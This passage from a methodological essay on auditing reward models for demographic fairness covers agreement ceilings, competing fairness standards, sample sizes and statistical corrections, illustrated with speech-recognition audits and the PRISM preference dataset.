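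Like a score gap, a ceiling doesn't show whether people are indifferent or firmly divided. They may also all dislike both responses and choose only because the form forces them to. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one-off anonymous choices can't distinguish these cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in hate speech data with three annotators per post, where a 2–1 split might just mean one annotator misread the post.

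Asking the same people twice helps. Saravanan and colleagues show that

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement of one person with themselves) = τ / 2

where τ measures lasting disagreement, from 0 for none to 1 for two equal and immovable camps. On an even split, two random members disagree half the time. If they belong to firm camps, they never contradict themselves, the difference is 0.5 and τ is 1. If they toss coins, they contradict themselves half the time, the difference is 0 and so is τ. Offering "neither" as an answer reveals the people who dislike both responses. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on simulated data, but the equation itself follows from simple algebra, provided that people answer independently the second time and don't just remember their first answer.

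The distinction matters because the ceiling is 50% in all of these cases, even though half the members of the group with two camps reliably get the response they don't want, while nobody in the indifferent group loses much.

### Preference conflict

When the majorities of two groups disagree, a model that ranks responses the same way for everyone can't reach both groups' ceilings. Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B prefer y1. Both groups have a ceiling of 80%, since the other 80% of B prefer y2. If the model puts y1 first, it agrees with 80% of A and 20% of B, so A has no shortfall and B has a shortfall of 60 points. If it puts y2 first, A has the 60-point shortfall instead.

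This is a preference conflict. Unlike the 90/10 and 60/40 groups, which could both reach their ceilings together, each group here can reach its ceiling only if the other falls short. More data won't fix this, since a developer who knew exactly what both groups want would still have to choose between them. The make-up of the data can only determine which group the model favors.

The impossibility applies to a single ranking. Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models, so that the share of models that score each response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In their tests on the four datasets, two to four models matched the annotators' splits more closely than any single ranking could. Someone still has to decide which model to use for each user. If the system picks a model at random, members of B will often get the response A prefers.

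### From a gap to under-representation

It is tempting to argue like this:

1. The reward model agrees with group B less often than with group A.
2. A model that captured both groups equally well would agree with them equally often.
3. So group B is under-represented in the preference data.

Li and colleagues come close to this argument. They suggest that gaps by religion, ethnicity and location may exist because annotators are unevenly distributed around the world, and that gaps by gender are smaller because men and women are more evenly represented among annotators. They did not test either suggestion.

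The first premise can mislead even when the measurements are correct. If one group of PRISM's participants asked more questions on which people generally disagree, the reward model's preferences would match that group's choices less often, even if both groups would have made the same choices on the same pairs of responses.

The 90/10 and 60/40 groups show that the second premise is false. Measuring shortfall instead of agreement fixes part of the problem, because a perfect model then shows no difference between those two groups. But when two groups' preferences conflict, even a model that knows both perfectly still has unequal shortfalls.

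Even if the model does serve group B badly, that doesn't show that group B is under-represented. A group is under-represented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of some reference population, such as the product's users. A group with 30% of the users and 30% of the data is not under-represented, but when 80% of its members prefer one response and 80% of everyone else prefers the other, the model will favor the majority's choice. Conversely, a model can serve a group that supplied no data as well as it serves everyone else, if their preferences are the same.

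Some evidence also suggests that unusual preferences hurt prediction more than a lack of data does. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict how individual people will rate a text, using 46 datasets on subjects such as hate speech and politeness. The algorithms did worse on people who disagreed more with other annotators. With the full rating range set to 1, squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference.

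This warning is useful, but it doesn't rule out under-representation. The study is correlational, its algorithms predicted each person's ratings instead of producing one score for everyone, and having few ratings from one person differs from having few members of a group in the data. Lowmanstone and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which models did worse on under-represented populations. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* describes one way this could happen, in which a smaller sample from a group increases the variance part of the model's error on that group.

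For the argument to be sound, an auditor must first show that B falls further below its ceiling than A does on the same pairs. The auditor must then separate the pairs on which the two groups' majorities agree from those on which they conflict. When the majorities agree, ranking the response they both like less first helps neither, so any shortfall on these pairs is avoidable. The auditor also needs B's share of the data and its share of the chosen population. Even this evidence would only make under-representation a plausible cause. The best test is to increase B's share of the data and see whether the shortfall shrinks.

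Equal agreement also doesn't prove that a model serves two groups equally well. Suppose that A splits 90/10 on each of four pairs and B splits 70/30, and that their majorities agree on three pairs and conflict on the fourth. If the model matches the shared majority on the first three pairs and B's majority on the fourth, it agrees with each group 70% of the time. There is no gap, but A has a shortfall of 20 points, because a model that always matched A's majority would reach 90% agreement with A. B has no shortfall, because 70% is the most it could get.

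### Which standard should an audit apply?

An auditor who has all these figures still has to decide which standard the model should meet. The table compares four. It covers many pairs like those in the two main examples, and it assumes that group A makes up 70% of users and that the model can side with A on some pairs and B on others. Each cell gives the best agreement rates the standard allows, first for A and then for B.

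| Standard | A splits 90/10, B splits 60/40 the same way | 80% of A and 20% of B prefer y1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agreement | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Equal shortfall | 90% and 60% | 50% and 50% |
| Highest possible minimum | 90% and 60% | 50% and 50% |
| Weight by population | 90% and 60% | 80% and 20% |

Equal agreement is the standard behind Li and colleagues' measure. It needs only one vote per pair, and it concerns what users experience. People who often get responses they dislike may not care that their group has a low ceiling, and a company could use a low ceiling as an excuse. But the first column shows that this standard can go badly wrong. Each time the model puts the less popular response first, agreement on that pair falls by 80 points for A and 20 for B, so their overall rates are equal only when the model does this half the time. Both groups are then worse off, and the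 model does no better than chance.

This is known as levelling down, a term that *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies to image classifiers that developers have tried to make fair. Li and colleagues' remedy, FaRM, runs some risk of it. They retrain a reward model to give equal scores to responses written in the voices of different groups, while penalising large changes to the model. One model's average agreement gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the model's score on a test of chat responses also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8. Agreement improved for groups that the model had served badly, but they report that agreement may fall slightly for some groups it had served well. They also recognise that a model could fully satisfy the equality requirement by giving every response the same score.

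Equal shortfall avoids this by requiring only what is possible. But the ceiling depends on where the auditor draws the group boundaries. If we merge the two groups in the second column, assuming they are the same size, the combined group splits 50/50. Its ceiling is 50% and its shortfall is zero, whichever response the model ranks first. B's 60-point shortfall disappears, although the same people still get the same responses. Any broad label carries this risk, as the difference between the Black speakers in Rochester and Princeville showed for speech.

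A minimum would protect the worst-off group without holding other groups back for the sake of equality. A fixed minimum of, say, 65% wouldn't work, because no ranking could reach it for a group that splits 60/40. The auditor would have to set the minimum relative to each group's ceiling. A minimum also gives the most influence to the group with the lowest measured rate, which will often be a small group with an unreliable estimate.

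Weighting by population gives every user one vote. This corrects for under-representation and satisfies the most people. In the second column, 62% of all users get the response they prefer, compared with 50% under the other standards. The familiar objection is that a smaller group can become a permanent minority. If B disagrees with A on prompt after prompt, B loses every time, even though its members are counted fairly.

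None of these standards accounts for whether one group has more at stake. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) argue that one group's view sometimes deserves priority because its members know more about the matter or have more to lose. They give the example of judging whether a social media post is toxic, where the view of the group it targets may deserve extra weight. That seems right for insults, but the auditor then has to decide who has the greater stake, and people disagree about that on many subjects.

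The choice of standard may matter less than it seems. All the standards except equal agreement give the same ranking for a pair when the groups' majorities agree on it. These three differ only when the majorities conflict, so an auditor should find out how often that happens before arguing about how to resolve the conflicts.

### Questions of fact and safety

On some prompts, agreement with a group is the wrong goal. BBQ, a test for stereotypes that Yang uses, has a question about a Christian man and a Muslim man who both ran from the scene of a bombing. In one version, the Christian man confesses. If most members of some group still preferred a response that blamed the Muslim man, a good reward model would have a low agreement rate with that group on this question.

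Safety is a harder case because groups may not share a standard for it. Halpern and colleagues accept that people may share one for safety, but not for questions on which backgrounds and beliefs differ. They add that a neutral answer or a refusal is often better than mirroring the population on highly contested subjects. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* that people disagree about safety too. For example, a question about alcohol may be harmless in one culture and inappropriate in another, and one group may see a joke about gender as satire while another sees it as discrimination. Their experiment only weakly supports this because the raters were three language models, but they also cite earlier work that found differences in judgements of harm between men and women and between age groups.

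A sensible audit would therefore sort prompts into matters of taste, fact and safety before calculating anything. It would measure agreement with each group on matters of taste, and correctness on matters of fact. For safety, it would treat clear cases like matters of fact and report group differences on the rest. Whoever sorts the prompts can influence the result, so the categories should be public.

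When a prompt has a right answer, the comparison with speech recognition works again, because an auditor can check whether the model is right equally often for every group. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model tested by Mire and colleagues correctly scored a refusal above a response that gave away the PIN. When they rewrote the prompt and responses in AAL, the model scored the response that gave away the PIN higher. An auditor can call that a mistake without asking which response AAL speakers prefer.

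## Choosing groups, sample sizes and statistics

After choosing a measure and a standard, an auditor then decides which groups to compare and how many people to ask. Speech recognition researchers have already made many of the possible mistakes, and the Fair-Speech dataset illustrates several of them.

### Raw gaps and the mix of speakers

Meta built Fair-Speech to test speech recognisers on different groups. The company paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands in their own words (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*). The speakers reported their age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. The table gives the word error rate (WER) of Whisper large-v2 for most of the groups.

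| Group | Speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 321 | 3.9% |
| Men | 272 | 7.9% |
| Aged 18–22 | 84 | 4.5% |
| Aged 23–30 | 95 | 4.6% |
| Aged 31–45 | 285 | 7.5% |
| Aged 46–65 | 129 | 3.7% |
| Black | 180 | 9.5% |
| White | 124 | 4.0% |
| Native American | 105 | 4.1% |
| Asian | 82 | 3.7% |
| Hispanic | 63 | 3.9% |
| Pacific Islander | 22 | 3.8% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 5.1% |
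| First language English | 482 | 6.1% |
| Other first language | 111 | 3.8% |

Some of these gaps are hard to believe. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that voices change little in middle age, so people aged 31 to 45 should not have twice the WER of slightly older people. Comparable studies find much smaller differences between men and women, and most find that non-native speakers are harder to recognise, not easier.

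They suspected that the groups differed in other ways, and tested this with a smaller version of Whisper and two other recognisers. They compared only groups that were alike on every recorded trait except one, such as men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, income and first language. The age gap disappeared and the gender gap was no longer statistically significant, but the gap for Black speakers remained. Among native English speakers, Black speakers had the highest WER in all three systems. This also explains why native speakers as a whole had looked worse than everyone else.

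The mix of speakers may not explain the whole gender gap, however. Men made more of the Black speakers' recordings than women did, and the table lets us estimate roughly how much that could matter. Whisper's WER averaged about 4.0% for speakers who were not Black. If only ethnicity affected WER and all 180 Black speakers were men, we would expect 7.6% for men and 4.0% for women, close to the actual figures. If 120 of them were men, we would expect 6.4% and 5.0%, a much smaller gap. So either nearly all the Black speakers were men, or Whisper was especially inaccurate for Black men, as were the five recognisers in the 2020 audit. In the second case, the gender gap is real but mostly confined to one ethnic group, and averaging over all the groups can hide it.

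Small samples could also hide a gap. Four age bands, two genders, seven ethnic groups, three income bands and two language groups make 336 combinations, or fewer than two speakers for each. Herron and colleagues report that women did much worse than men in some combinations and much better in others. They conclude that they can reasonably rule out a broad effect of gender or age, but a test with so few people in each combination could easily miss a moderate one.

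### Average by person first

A group's agreement rate should be the average of its members' rates. Suppose one annotator in a group of ten supplies 200 judgements and the reward model matches 80% of them, while the other nine supply 20 each and it matches 60%. Pooling all 380 judgements gives an agreement rate of 71%. Averaging each person's rate first gives 62%, which describes the group better. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by person first for speech, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does the same to measure how well models predict people's choices between chatbot responses.

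The order matters even more for judging whether a gap could be due to chance. A person who is hard to predict once is probably hard to predict again, so 200 judgements from one person are much weaker evidence about a group than one judgement each from 200 people. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups with the same true WER, each with 100 speakers and 5,000 utterances. A speaker one standard deviation worse than typical made about 1.5 times as many errors as a typical speaker. The usual significance test, which treats every utterance as independent, found a false gap 43% of the time, when it should have found one 5% of the time.

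The same thing happens with real recordings. LibriSpeech, a standard collection of people reading audiobooks, has two test sets with 40 and 33 speakers. The usual test found that men's WER was significantly lower than women's in one set (by 14%) and significantly higher in the other (by 34%). When Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between speakers, neither result was significant.

Some speakers in Fair-Speech had a WER above 1, and Herron and colleagues removed such extreme cases so that a few unusual people would not determine a group's average. That is reasonable for studying how a group's speech affects a recogniser. In an audit of a reward model, the same step would remove the people the model serves worst, so the auditor should report the result with and without them.

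### A regression for errors and one for agreement

Liu and colleagues' solution is a mixed-effects Poisson regression. It treats the number of errors in utterance j by speaker i as a random count with an expected value λ, where

log λ_ij = log N_ij + μ_g(i) + r_i + θ · x_ij

N is the number of words in the utterance, so the expected number of errors rises in proportion to length. Each group has its own μ, and e raised to the difference between two groups' values of μ is the ratio of their error rates. The random effect r is the speaker's deviation from the group, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the regression estimates. Including r makes the uncertainty in the gap depend on the number of speakers as well as the number of utterances. The last term adjusts for other traits x, such as age. A Poisson distribution suits error counts because it has no upper limit, and a recogniser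 that inserts words can make more errors than there are words in the utterance.

The random effect and the adjustment solve different problems, so one can't replace the other. Veliche and colleagues applied this regression to one of Meta's own recognisers and found that men's WER was 1.39 times women's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 1.53. But they included only one trait at a time, so the estimate still mixes gender with ethnicity, despite its narrow interval. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues gave 90% of one group and 10% of the other a trait that raised errors by about 11%. A comparison without adjustment found a false gap 83% of the time, while the regression that included the trait found one 5% of the time.

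A reward model either agrees with a judgement or doesn't, so the natural counterpart is a logistic regression:

log [ P(agree_ij) / (1 − P(agree_ij)) ] = μ_g(i) + a_i + b_j + θ · x_ij

Here a is the random effect of annotator i and b is the random effect of prompt j. The prompt needs its own effect because some choices are hard to predict for everyone. If 50 people judge the same near-tie, their 50 results are not independent evidence about the model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of agreement, which is 0.99 for an agreement rate of 73% and 0.75 for a rate of 68%. For a typical annotator and prompt, that gap of 5 percentage points is a difference of 0.24 between two values of μ. The auditor should convert the result back to percentage points, because few readers think in log odds.

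This equation assumes that a group's disadvantage is the same on every prompt. If two groups' preferences conflict on some prompts and match on others, the auditor should add a random effect for each combination of group and prompt. The regression also can't show whether a group's disadvantage comes from the model serving it badly, from a lower agreement ceiling or, in data such as PRISM's, from the group asking harder questions.

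### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor surveys n people in each of two groups and calculates each person's agreement rate. If these rates have a standard deviation of σ within each group, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The gap counts as significant if it is more than zα standard errors from zero. For the usual two-sided 5% test, zα is 1.96. A true gap of exactly that size would be detected only half the time, because half of all samples would fall below the threshold. To detect it 80% of the time, the true gap δ has to be another zβ = 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. So the auditor needs

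δ > (zα + zβ) · σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n > 2(zα + zβ)² σ² / δ²

Herron and colleagues use σ = 0.15 and δ = 0.10, which they consider reasonable for WER, and get about 35 people per group. They describe the test as one-sided, but a one-sided test would use zα = 1.645 and require about 28 people per group, so the published figure matches the stricter two-sided test. By this standard, Fair-Speech has too few Pacific Islander and Middle Eastern speakers.

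Gaps in preferences may well be smaller. With the same σ, detecting a 5-point gap in agreement takes about 141 people per group, since halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed. Recruiting more people from the larger group helps, but the size of the smaller group still limits how small a gap the auditor can detect. If one group has 17 members, the auditor can't reliably detect a gap much below 10 points, however many people are in the other.

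Nobody can make up for a shortage of people by asking each of them more questions. If a group's average agreement rate is p and each person judges m pairs, the variance of the measured personal rates is

σ² + (p(1 − p) − σ²) / m

The first part is the real variation between people, and the second is noise from measuring each person with only a few judgements. Collecting more judgements per person shrinks only the second part. The table shows the effect for a 5-point gap when p is 0.7 and σ is 0.15.

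| Judgements per person | People per group | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 377 | 1,885 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 153 | 15,300 |
| Unlimited | 141 | Unlimited |

Going from 20 to 100 judgements per person means each group needs 47 fewer people, but it almost quadruples the total number of judgements. Where recruiting is cheap, it is better to ask many people a few questions each. An auditor who also wants to know which individuals the model serves badly needs more judgements from each person, because five are far too few to identify them.

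The least reliable input to these figures is σ, which comes from speech recognition. The auditor should estimate it in a pilot study and subtract the sampling noise, because rates based on 20 judgements per person have a standard deviation of about 0.10 even if the model serves everyone equally well.

Results from very few annotators can be misleading. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, annotators at first seemed to make more accurate predictions about people of their own gender. The correlation was 0.78 across 14 data points, but these came from only two annotators. The correlation collapsed after a third annotator joined, a man who did well at predicting a mostly female group.

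### Gaps that appear by chance

Many audits, including *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, reduce their results to one number, the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this number is too high on average, because random error raises some groups' measured rates and lowers others', and the measure uses only the highest and lowest.

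The problem gets worse as the auditor divides people into more groups. Suppose a model serves everyone equally well, and 600 people (σ = 0.15) are split into groups of equal size. The gap expected by chance is 1 percentage point with two groups, 6 points with ten and 10 points with 20. A model can therefore seem less fair by country than by gender only because there are more countries.

Testing every pair of groups has a similar problem. Fair-Speech's seven ethnic groups make 21 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about one false gap on average, even if a recogniser were equally accurate for every group. The auditor can avoid much of this problem by choosing a few comparisons before seeing the results.

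For a single summary of many groups, Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of the group rates, because the part due to chance is easy to subtract:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error

Suppose the measured rates of ten groups have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and each rate has a standard error of 2 points. The corrected variance is 6.25 − 4 = 2.25, so the true standard deviation between groups is about 1.5 points. For a reward model, the standard errors have to be calculated from the variation between people. If the auditor calculates them from the number of judgements, they will be too small and the auditor will subtract too little.

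A confidence interval needs a further correction if it comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data many times and recalculating the result. Each new sample adds random error to the error already in the data, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally well-served groups, so the true variance between groups was zero. Their 95% intervals never contained zero when they corrected once, and almost always did when they corrected twice. On US census data, the correction removed apparently clear evidence that an income classifier's performance varied by race and age.

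### Intersections and merged categories

Comparing groups on one trait at a time can miss a gap entirely. Suppose a reward model's preferences match the choices of young men and older women 75% of the time, and those of young women and older men 65% of the time. If the four groups are the same size, the agreement rate is 70% for men, women, younger people and older people. The gap appears only when age and gender are considered together. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 to describe how discrimination against people with several marginalised identities can differ from discrimination based on any one of them.

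Studying intersections of groups takes far more people. An auditor comparing men with women can use everyone in the sample, but testing whether the gender gap differs between young and old people means subtracting one gap from another, which adds up the errors of all four averages. Detecting a 5-point difference between two gaps takes about 1,130 people in total, four times the 282 needed to detect a 5-point gap.

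Many researchers leave small groups out. Veliche and colleagues omitted non-binary speakers and speakers over 65, and Gupta and colleagues dropped Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander annotators from a hate speech dataset because they had too few labels. This avoids unreliable figures, but it also means nobody learns how well a system serves these people.

Merging groups is sometimes better. Herron and colleagues suggest combining age bands when there is no reason to expect a difference between them, and putting rare first languages into an "other" category. But a merged category can hide differences between its members. The "Asian" category in one speech dataset they discuss includes speakers from both South and East Asia, whose accents have little in common. An auditor of preferences has less basis for deciding which groups to merge, because there is no equivalent of phonetics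 for predicting which groups should be alike.

Multilevel models are a compromise that estimates all the groups together. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses them to study how people of different backgrounds judge the safety of chatbot conversations. The estimate for an intersection with only eight members moves most of the way towards what the rest of the data would predict for people with those traits, while the estimate for one with 800 hardly moves. Every group stays in the results, with a wide interval if it has little data. But if the reward model captures a small group's preferences unusually badly, that group will look more typical than it is.

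An auditor looking for the worst-served intersection should also expect some false alarms. Herron and colleagues found that Whisper's WER was highest for a small intersection of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Native Hawaiians overall did much better than Black speakers. They judged whether a group was large enough by putting its observed gap into the sample-size formula, which gives a smaller minimum when the gap is larger. As they recognise, this makes a group whose gap is large by chance more likely to pass. The auditor should fix the formula's gap, δ, in advance and check any surprising result on new people.

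### Finding badly served people without labels

An auditor may have no group labels, or labels that miss the differences that matter. Amazon researchers faced this problem with the voice assistant Alexa because they did not know its users' demographics. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways to address it.

The first method grouped speakers by location. The researchers looked for ZIP codes in which at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category, and chose the category with the worst results. This group covered 431 ZIP codes and 0.8% of the data, and its WER was 42% higher than everyone else's. The second method grouped speakers by the sound of their voices. A neural network turned each speaker's voice into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorted the speakers into 50 clusters of similar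 voices. The researchers then took the 10% of clusters in which the recogniser was least confident. These speakers made up 10% of the data, and their WER was 65% higher.

So clustering found a larger gap that affected many more people. But the two results come from different datasets, and each method picked out the worst groups it could find. Picking groups this way exaggerates the gap for the same reason that subtracting the lowest rate from the highest does. It is safer to choose the clusters using half of the people and measure the gap on the other half.

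Dheram and colleagues also found that two human transcribers disagreed on 27% of utterances in the badly recognised clusters and 20% elsewhere. Some of the recognition gap may therefore reflect speech that is hard for anyone to make out, much as low agreement between annotators limits how well a reward model can do.

This method is harder to use for preferences. An auditor can describe a voice without knowing how many errors the recogniser made, but the obvious way to describe someone's taste is by their choices, which also determine whether the reward model agrees with them. If the auditor clusters people by their mismatches with the model, the clusters will differ in agreement by construction. The auditor should instead build the clusters from some of each person's choices and measure agreement on the rest.

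Methods that first estimate each person's preferences and then cluster them need a lot of data per person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) notes that they become unreliable when data are limited. Its method instead learns the clusters and their reward models together, as does the method in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026). Both methods train reward models, and an auditor who borrowed them would still need to make separate choices for testing.

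Auditors can also usefully combine clusters with demographic labels. *Are you sure?* (2025) clusters annotators by how uncertain a content moderation model is about their annotations, then checks whether the four clusters differ in demographic make-up, and treats the model as fair if they don't. This standard is too lenient, because a model can serve a cluster badly even if the cluster includes every demographic group. But auditors can use the check to learn whether demographic labels describe the people the model serves badly.

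### How well traits predict individual judgements

Recent studies have found that demographic traits predict very little about how one person will judge one text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied three datasets in which people of known background marked texts as offensive or not. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. An earlier analysis of eight datasets by Deng and colleagues, summarised in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), also found that observable traits explain only a limited part of the differences between annotators.

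People seem to have similar preferences between chatbot responses. Chen and colleagues predicted the choices of PRISM participants with a model that ignored who they were, and it ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered this by 0.55 points. Participants did differ consistently, most of all in how much they rewarded longer responses, but about six conversations per person were too few to measure any individual's taste well. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 of the participants returned two years later to try new models. They liked a model tuned to their own earlier choices only marginally more than one tuned to everyone's.

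Combinations of traits may be better predictors than single traits. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations contribute substantially to predictions, and notes that an earlier study that found no benefit had used one trait at a time. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

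The increase to 6.9% is weak evidence. The analysis had random effects for prompts but not for people, so it greatly overstated how informative 15,000 ratings from 100 people are about traits. It also used 24 predictors. In an ordinary regression, 24 meaningless traits would appear to explain about a quarter of the differences between 100 people's average ratings. The method that selected the predictors limits this problem but does not remove it.

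A trait may also matter only for some content. Gupta and colleagues' hate speech model used both the annotator's ethnic group and the group that a post was about, and scored 0.65 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. A model that used only the group the post was about scored 0.49. The two models also differ in design, so the annotators' ethnicity may not account for the whole improvement, but ethnicity plausibly matters more for judging a slur than for judging a recipe.

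Groups can differ substantially even when these percentages are small. If two groups differ by d in the share who call a text offensive, two people from the same group agree more often than two people from different groups by d² on average. The 3.1-point gap in agreement that Wang and colleagues found therefore corresponds to a typical difference of about 18 points between groups, since 0.18² is about 0.03. Likewise, if a reward model agrees with one group 75% of the time and with another of equal size 65% of the time, group membership explains only 1.2% of the variance in agreement, though most people would call the 10-point gap serious.

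Averaging makes such differences visible. The variance from individual differences in a group's average shrinks in proportion to the number of people, but a real difference between groups stays the same. When Wang and colleagues gave language models the annotators' traits, the models' predictions of individual judgements barely improved, but their error in predicting group averages fell by about a tenth.

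An auditor also can't tell from low predictive power whether a reward model serves groups equally. Chen and colleagues tested whether knowing someone's traits helps to predict their choices. Even if traits help little, a reward model could still agree with one group less often.

A group average is a limited guide to how well a reward model reflects any one person's preferences. Suppose a model agrees with group A 5 percentage points more often than with group B, and individual agreement rates within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the rates follow a normal distribution, about 37% of the people in A have a lower agreement rate than the average member of B. Collecting more data from B to fix the gap might do nothing for them, so the auditor should publish the spread of individual rates alongside the group averages.

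## Agreement with each group's own choices

Most of the evidence on how well reward models predict different groups' choices comes from one dataset, PRISM, which Li and colleagues used to audit nine reward models. They found gaps between groups for all nine traits they examined. Some of these gaps are probably real, but the largest may come from a few participants.

### Who took part in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the UK and the US, they drew samples of about 300 people matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and 64% of those who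 went on to rate responses were white.

A survey recorded each participant's age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. Participants described their religion and ethnicity in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories.

Participants then had six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the best-rated model, which offered two responses at each later turn. Nobody told participants what a good response looks like, so the 68,371 ratings reflect their own tastes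 rather than a company's rubric.

### How the choice of participants changes the winner

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings and checked how the ranking changed from group to group. PaLM 2, a Google model, fell four places when they counted only participants in the US. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The shifts in Asia and Africa are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because PRISM has only 57 participants in Asia and 114 in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people often disagree about which of the top ten models is best.

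In a second, more informative experiment, a sample of people picked their favourite model, which was then imposed on everyone and scored by how well the population had rated it. In the US, a panel of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by 100 people of all genders. A developer looking only at average ratings would have preferred a panel of 100 white people to a representative one, because the population as a whole liked its choices slightly better, even though non-white participants liked them less.

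No model pleased everyone, regardless of who chose it. When the most popular model in the US appeared beside three others, participants rated it highest 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected from a random choice but still less than half.

### The audit of nine reward models

Li and colleagues turned PRISM's ratings into pairs, counting the higher-rated response as the participant's choice. Four rated responses give six pairs. They then ran nine freely available reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, on these pairs. To calculate each group's agreement rate, they pooled all its members' pairs without averaging by person first.

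The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest group for each trait, in percentage points. The last column shows how many of the nine models had a p-value below 0.05 in the paper's significance test.

| Trait | People in smallest group | Range of gaps | Average gap | Gap expected by chance | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | 7.8–16.1 | 11.6 | 10 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 7.7 | 5 | 4 |
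| Location | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 5.9 | 3 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 5.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Education | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 4.4 | 7 | 2 |
| Age | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 3.7 | 2 | 8 |
| Employment | 43 | 1.3–5.3 | 3.7 | 3 | 8 |
| Marital status | 21 | 2.0–7.3 | 3.6 | 2 | 7 |
| Gender | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |

A reward model trained on PRISM itself ranked 64% of pairs correctly for participants outside its training data, according to *PEBS* (2026). That is only 14 points above chance, so a 6-point gap between two places would be large.

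Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most. Their figures hardly support their suggestion that larger reward models tend to be fairer, and they warn that the models' training data differ too. Averaged over the nine traits, the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, has the widest gaps (6.6 points), and a model with 7 billion has the narrowest (4.4). The largest model has the smallest age gap in the study and also the largest religion gap.

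Two of the reward models were built from the same Mistral language model but trained on different preference data. Their religion gaps were 14.9 and 9.9 points. Li and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the data affect fairness. This is plausible, but the religion gap is the least reliable figure in the audit.

### Which gaps could be chance

The column of gaps expected by chance is a rough estimate, calculated from the group sizes, and does not come from the audit. It shows the gap we would see if a model served every group equally well. The estimate assumes that participants' measured agreement rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. This is a cautious figure, because each participant supplied about 45 pairs and sampling error alone would spread the rates by 7 or 8 points.

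Religion has by far the largest gap, but chance could produce nearly all of it. PRISM includes three Sikhs, five Hindus, six followers of folk religions and ten Buddhists. The average for three people has a standard error of about 6 points, so a group this small can easily land far above or below the rest by chance. Li and colleagues excluded Oceania, which had one participant, but kept these groups. The large religion gap in all nine reward models is only weak evidence that the gap is real, because the models were tested on the same few people.

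The gaps for age and location look more reliable, since on average they are about twice what chance would produce and neither depends on a tiny group. But if agreement rates vary by 15 points from person to person, as in the earlier sample-size examples, every figure in the chance column grows by half, and the age and location gaps are then not far above chance. The gaps for gender and ethnicity are close to chance even without this increase. The ethnicity gap might be more distinguishable from chance without the two smallest groups, the eight Indigenous and 12 Middle Eastern participants.

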